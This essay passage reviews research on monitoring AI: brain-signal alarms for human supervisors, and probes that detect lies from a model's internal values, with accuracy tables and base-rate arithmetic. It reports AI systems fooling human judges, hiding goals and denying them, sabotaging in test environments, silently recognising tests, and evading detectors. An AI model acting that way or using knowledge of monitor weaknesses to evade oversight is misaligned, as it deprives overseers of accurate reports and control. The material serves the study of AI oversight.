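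*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a simpler question. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to rate each one satisfactory or not. A decoder correctly predicted 80.7% of the ratings from brain waves recorded before the button press. The researchers then built a system that rewrote the request and produced a new image whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%.

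However, they compared the final image with the first attempt and don't report a comparison with a system that made the same number of new attempts without any brain signal. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from trying again. Their main aim was to help people who cannot easily speak or type. Even an unreliable signal could be useful to those people, but someone who can press a "try again" button has much less reason to wear electrodes.

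### Making a model's workings more like a person's

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that the brain is a promising model for safe AI because people are the only known agents with general intelligence, usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, and have evolved to cooperate. If researchers understood how the brain produces these traits, they might be able to build them into machines. The paper considers several ways to do this, including simulating brains in detail and training AI models on brain recordings.

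An image model might label a cow on a beach as a camel because most camels in its training pictures stood on sand. Mineault and colleagues call this kind of mistake, which no person would make, an "alien error". In principle, researchers could show a person and the model the same three pictures: a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand. The person's brain might respond more similarly to the two cows, while the model's internal values might be more similar for the two pictures with sand. During training, the researchers would penalise the model for this mismatch as well as for wrong labels, which would push it to rely more on the animal.

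An advantage of this proposal over a brain-based alarm is that nobody has to work out what the person was thinking. Researchers can instead check whether the trained model makes fewer mistakes on new pictures. But when Mineault and colleagues wrote their roadmap, nobody had clearly demonstrated that training on brain data made a model safer. They describe many of its ideas as "in embryonic form".

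They also acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, so copying a whole brain would copy its faults. They recommend copying only selected traits, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds, and warn that some of this research could increase the risks. Humans can also deceive others for years, as Aldrich Ames did to the CIA for nearly nine years, so making a model more human may reduce strange errors without making it more honest.

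The approach would also need a lot of data. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), training one general-purpose model of brain activity takes tens of thousands of hours of recordings. The paper predicts that demand from AI developers will encourage companies to collect brain data outside hospitals and laboratories, where the new neural data laws may not protect people.

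### One alarm in thirteen

Training can work with a noisy signal because the errors average out. Suppose a robot tries one good grasp and one bad grasp 100 times each, and a decoder reacts to 80% of bad grasps and 20% of good ones. The decoder will react to the bad grasp about 80 times and the good one about 20 times. Chance will rarely change either number by more than ten, so the robot can easily learn which grasp is better.

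An alarm has to judge each action by itself. Suppose an AI agent pays 1,000 invoices while a supervisor watches, and 20 of the payments are wrong. If a decoder correctly classifies 80% of the wrong payments and 80% of the correct ones, it will flag 16 wrong payments and 196 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 13 will be real. Zhang and colleagues' decoder was about this accurate, but they tested it on an even mix of satisfactory and unsatisfactory images and left out images that people rated inconsistently.

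The same base rate problem makes polygraph screening fail, but an invoice is much easier to check than an employee's loyalty. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing the 212 flagged payments takes about 18 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. Checking only those could be worthwhile if the company can accept missing four wrong payments. The alarms would be less useful if the agent had to stop at each one, because the supervisor would soon learn that nearly all were false and might start to ignore them.

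The company could employ three supervisors and combine their signals. If the decoders' errors were independent, the results would be:

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Wrong payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor reacts | 16 | 196 | 4 |
| At least two of three react | 18 | 102 | 2 |
| All three react | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The third rule makes alarms much more believable but misses half of the wrong payments. The calculation also assumes that all three people see what is wrong, but a well-forged invoice may fool all of them.

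### What the supervisor doesn't notice

Even a perfect decoder can detect only what a person perceives. If the supervisor noticed only 10 of the 20 wrong payments, the decoder would flag only those 10.

The way researchers train some decoders makes this limit explicit. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, had 12 people watch a character move through a maze and press a button whenever it seemed to go against an arrow on the screen. They labelled a move as an error if the participant pressed the button, whether or not the move was wrong, so their decoder learned to detect whether the participant thought the move was an error.

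Misleading cues also made that opinion harder to decode. Sometimes a tone confirmed whether the character had followed the arrow, and sometimes it indicated the opposite. A standard decoder was right 84% of the time when the tone agreed with the picture and 77% when it did not. A decoder that the team designed to handle such conflicts scored 88% and 82%. All of these figures may overstate how well an alarm would work without a button press. The researchers centred the "error" recordings on the button press and the others on the character's arrival at a junction, so the decoders may partly have detected finger movement.

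If developers train an AI system to avoid such reactions, it may learn to hide its mistakes from the supervisor instead of making fewer of them. This has already happened with ordinary human feedback. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object to the people judging it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that standard training on human feedback made a language model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. People with a few minutes to check its answers accepted incorrect ones more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 on programming problems.

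Brain signals could make this worse. A person who spends five minutes on an invoice may find a forged signature, but an error-related potential captures only what they noticed in the first second. Many serious AI mistakes, such as a subtle flaw in a long program, don't look wrong at any particular moment. Some researchers therefore look for signs of deception inside the AI model instead of measuring the person watching it.

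### Is the supervisor paying attention?

Checking whether a supervisor is paying attention is a more modest aim, and evidence from driving suggests it can help. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had repeatedly looked down at a phone during the trip. Uber could review video of its drivers but rarely did. A gaze-tracking camera with an alarm would probably have caught this lapse. The European Union now requires new cars to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted.

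People who supervise AI are likely to have similar lapses, because watching a system that is usually right is dull. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Some of Santaniello and colleagues' participants called watching the software play "boring", and the researchers suspect that boredom weakened their brain signals. A brain-based alarm may therefore work worst when supervisors are bored and most likely to miss mistakes.

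But looking at something doesn't guarantee noticing it. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer, and added a picture of a gorilla to one set of scans. Twenty did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it, so a gaze monitor would have recorded them as attentive.

People also adapt to monitors. In a 2024 study by America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month with a system that reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. They learned to respond quickly to the reminders, but also became more likely to look away or take both hands off the wheel just before and after each one. Some Tesla owners have hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car wrongly detects that they are holding it.

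Checking that a supervisor means to approve an action is harder still. A careful supervisor may be tense while approving a risky but correct payment, and one who has stopped reading may be calm while clicking "yes". To validate a sensor for this purpose, researchers would need evidence other than the click of which approvals people meant. A company could instead ask the supervisor to type in the amount and the recipient before approving a large payment, which would at least show that the supervisor had read both.

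### What monitoring would reveal about workers

A sensor that follows a supervisor's eyes, pulse or brain waves all day will also pick up tiredness and stress, and perhaps illness. An employer could use this to decide whom to promote or dismiss. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that an electronics company in Hangzhou had put brain-wave sensors in its workers' caps and used the readings to adjust their breaks. An official at a Chinese power company credited similar monitoring with about two billion yuan in extra profit. Even if the profit was real, workers may have tried harder only because they believed, like the subjects of the bogus pipeline experiments, that the device could read their minds.

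The EU's AI Act bans inferring workers' emotions but does not count fatigue as an emotion, so a company could probably monitor whether a supervisor was falling asleep. It would have more trouble justifying a system that judged whether the supervisor was bored or resentful. In the United States, the 1988 polygraph law probably does not restrict attention monitors, but it might restrict a sensor meant to show whether an employee's approval was sincere.

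Airports test screeners' attention without measuring their bodies. Software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. A company could similarly add 50 fake invoices containing errors to the thousands that a supervisor sees. If the supervisor caught 40, the company would know that they missed about one in five mistakes of that kind, whether they were tired, distracted or fooled. It would still not know how often they missed kinds of mistakes that nobody had thought to plant.

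## Do lie detectors for AI models meet the same difficulties?

Lie detectors for AI models meet most of the same difficulties as the polygraph. Researchers struggle to establish what counts as a lie, rule out other causes of the signal and find rare lies among many honest answers. But they can now detect many of a model's false statements from the calculations inside it, and the best published accuracy is well above the polygraph's. Their main advantage is that they can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a person.

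Developers mostly check a model by reading its output and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries that this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

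### How the detector works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. Researchers record these internal values while the model produces statements they have labelled honest or deceptive. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. Let *h* be the list of values at one layer and *w* the list of weights the probe has learned. The probe calculates a score, *s*, and turns it into a probability:

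*s* = *w* · *h* + *c*

probability of a lie = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

The dot combines the two lists as in the brain-scan formula, and *c* is a constant. A large positive score gives a probability near 1, and a large negative score gives a probability near 0.

One lie detector for AI models resembles a polygraph session. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes it and comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers told each model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They asked the model which country a famous city is in, then asked whether it had lied. They trained a probe on the model's internal values at the point where it answered yes or no.

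### How accurate are the detectors?

Cooney and colleagues scored detectors by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%. When they told models to lie about trivia, this probe and two other detectors had median scores of 81% to 85%. When they trained the same models to hide something and deny it, the scores fell to between 50% and 65%.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, about three-quarters of them made by adding follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing datasets. Their larger probes also read several layers and many words at once. The polygraph's median accuracy index in laboratory studies was 0.86. Theirs were mostly higher:

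| What the probe had to detect | Accuracy index |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces | 0.987 |
| Sabotage in BashArena, a similar test | 0.980 |
| False answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Denials of a hidden goal by eight specially trained models | Median 0.91, from 0.63 to 0.997 |

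The National Research Council wanted to know what polygraph charts add to other evidence, and AI researchers can measure this for probes. In the sabotage tests, the best AI monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, almost as high as the probes. The difference was larger when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of innocent actions. At that setting, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a strong text monitor did. For hidden goals, the probe added nothing on average to the much simpler method of asking the model whether it had told the truth and comparing its probabilities of answering yes and no.

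But a probe can also use information that the text doesn't contain. In one test, two models each denied having a certain hidden goal, and only one was lying. Their written reasoning had been removed, but the probe still told them apart with an index of 0.995.

Small technical choices can change such figures a great deal. In a well-known 2025 experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies with a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the published code did not set the cut-off as the paper described. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

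### What counts as a lie?

Researchers usually say that a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. But it is hard to establish what a model believes, or whether "believes" is the right word. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare three kinds of deception: a stick insect's camouflage, an opossum playing dead, and a poker player's bluff. Only the poker player acts because of what someone else will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be more like the opossum, so a detector that works on it might miss a model that bluffs.

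Telling a model to lie raises the same problem as telling a student to commit a mock crime. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a popular honesty test, in which it played a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini answered with stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When they asked who would probably write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. In another experiment they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. They think the instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

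Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or keep secrets, and found limited evidence of such beliefs. They then trained their own models, including one that treats its user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was more than a memorised response, they gave the model tasks such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine ending. The better of two versions acted on the belief 78% of the time.

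They also kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. This selects lies already visible in the reasoning, much as polygraph field studies select suspects who confess. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning, one of which scored 82% on the trained models.

Models can also produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model used in many earlier experiments, 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. In four of its answers, it claimed to have a hidden objective or something similar, although nobody had trained it to have one.

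Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by training their probes mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. If the conversation shows that a software test failed but the model reports that it passed, nobody has to guess what the model believes. They estimate that fewer than 1% of their labels are wrong.

Testing a probe on a model with a hidden goal still requires a judgment about what the model believes. The team trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Either the probe missed those lies, or the model in its "free user" role did not believe it had the goal. Hollinsworth and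 colleagues favour the second explanation, but they would need evidence from outside the probe to confirm it.

The political questions come closest to unprompted lying, because the researchers did not tell the models to lie. But the team used another AI model to judge which answers were false, and kept only those it rated clearly deceptive or fully truthful. Excluding doubtful cases makes a detector look more accurate, as excluding inconclusive results does in polygraph studies. In the sabotage tests, the agents were following instructions to pursue a hidden task. Researchers still have no large collection of confirmed cases in which a capable model lied strategically for reasons of its own.

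### Is the probe detecting lies or disobedience?

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined what older probes had learned by having three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It counted the characters' false claims as lies because the models gave correct answers when they weren't playing a role. By that standard, the Bird Labs model's denials to free users might also be lies.

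Most of the older probes did well at first. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character. They also tested whether the probes confused honesty with obedience. In one example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]", which is obedient but wrong. These are some of the accuracy indexes for Llama 3.3 70B:

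| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Chat answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The new probe's training data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An index near zero means the probe almost always rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe partly on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so that truth and obedience conflicted. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them.

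Such probes may still confuse lying with other things. On a different model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same instruction. The brain researchers who corrected their program for selfishness faced the same limit.

Models also seem to have no single internal sign of lying. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pattern a probe relied on, then looked for another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 patterns, depending on the model. Some may be specific to particular kinds of lie, which would help explain why detectors often fail on kinds they weren't trained on. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes this weakness.

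### What does a 1% false positive rate mean for ten million answers?

Suppose a company's model gives ten million answers a day and 1,000 of them are lies. A probe that flags 1% of honest answers will raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. If it also catches 73.2% of the lies, or 732, about one alarm in 138 will be real. With the original figure of 96%, still only about one in 105 would be real. The correction has a larger effect on the number of missed lies, which rises from 40 to 268 a day.

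The problem also affects AI agents, which may take 100 steps to finish a task. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, about 63% of harmless tasks will set it off at least once. Hollinsworth and colleagues had trouble with false positives in their longer tests, which they reduced by asking specifically about a hidden side task instead of asking generally about anything the user hadn't requested. Polygraph examiners also do better with specific questions, but a developer may not know in advance what to ask about.

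Developers have better ways to follow up an alarm than an agency looking for a spy does. They can read the agent's log, rerun its code or pass the case to a slower and more expensive monitor. If a second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real ones, about 1,000 false alarms and 659 real ones would remain each day. A large company might be able to handle that many, but 341 lies a day would still get through.

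### What researchers can do to a model but not to a person

Researchers with access to a model can read every one of its internal values exactly, which no polygraph or brain scanner allows, but they still have to work out what the values mean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal values in words and another to reconstruct the values from the description. When Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

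Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times from the same starting point, while a person remembers the last session and may react less each time. Hollinsworth and colleagues used quiz questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a misleading hint and repeated each question up to 16 times to collect both honest and false answers to the same question. But repetition can't correct a probe that makes the same mistake every time.

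A model also allows a much more controlled comparison than a polygraph test, in which the accusing and comparison questions differ in many ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model whether it had answered truthfully, inserted "Yes" as its reply, then replaced it with "No", and subtracted one probe score from the other. The two conditions differed only in that reply.

Researchers can change a model's internal values and see what happens, while a polygraph examiner cannot switch off a suspect's fear to see whether the chart changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, altered models' behaviour by adjusting individual neurons, the small units that make up a model. They also compared neurons before and after extra training to find behaviours that the training had hidden. Altering neurons can show whether a pattern helps to cause deception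 or merely accompanies it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that a pattern can reveal deception without controlling it.

Developers can also train a model against a detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* found that this can lead the model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for turning internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A developer who relaxed other safeguards because a monitor raised no alarm would be making the same mistake as an agency that trusts an employee because they passed a polygraph.
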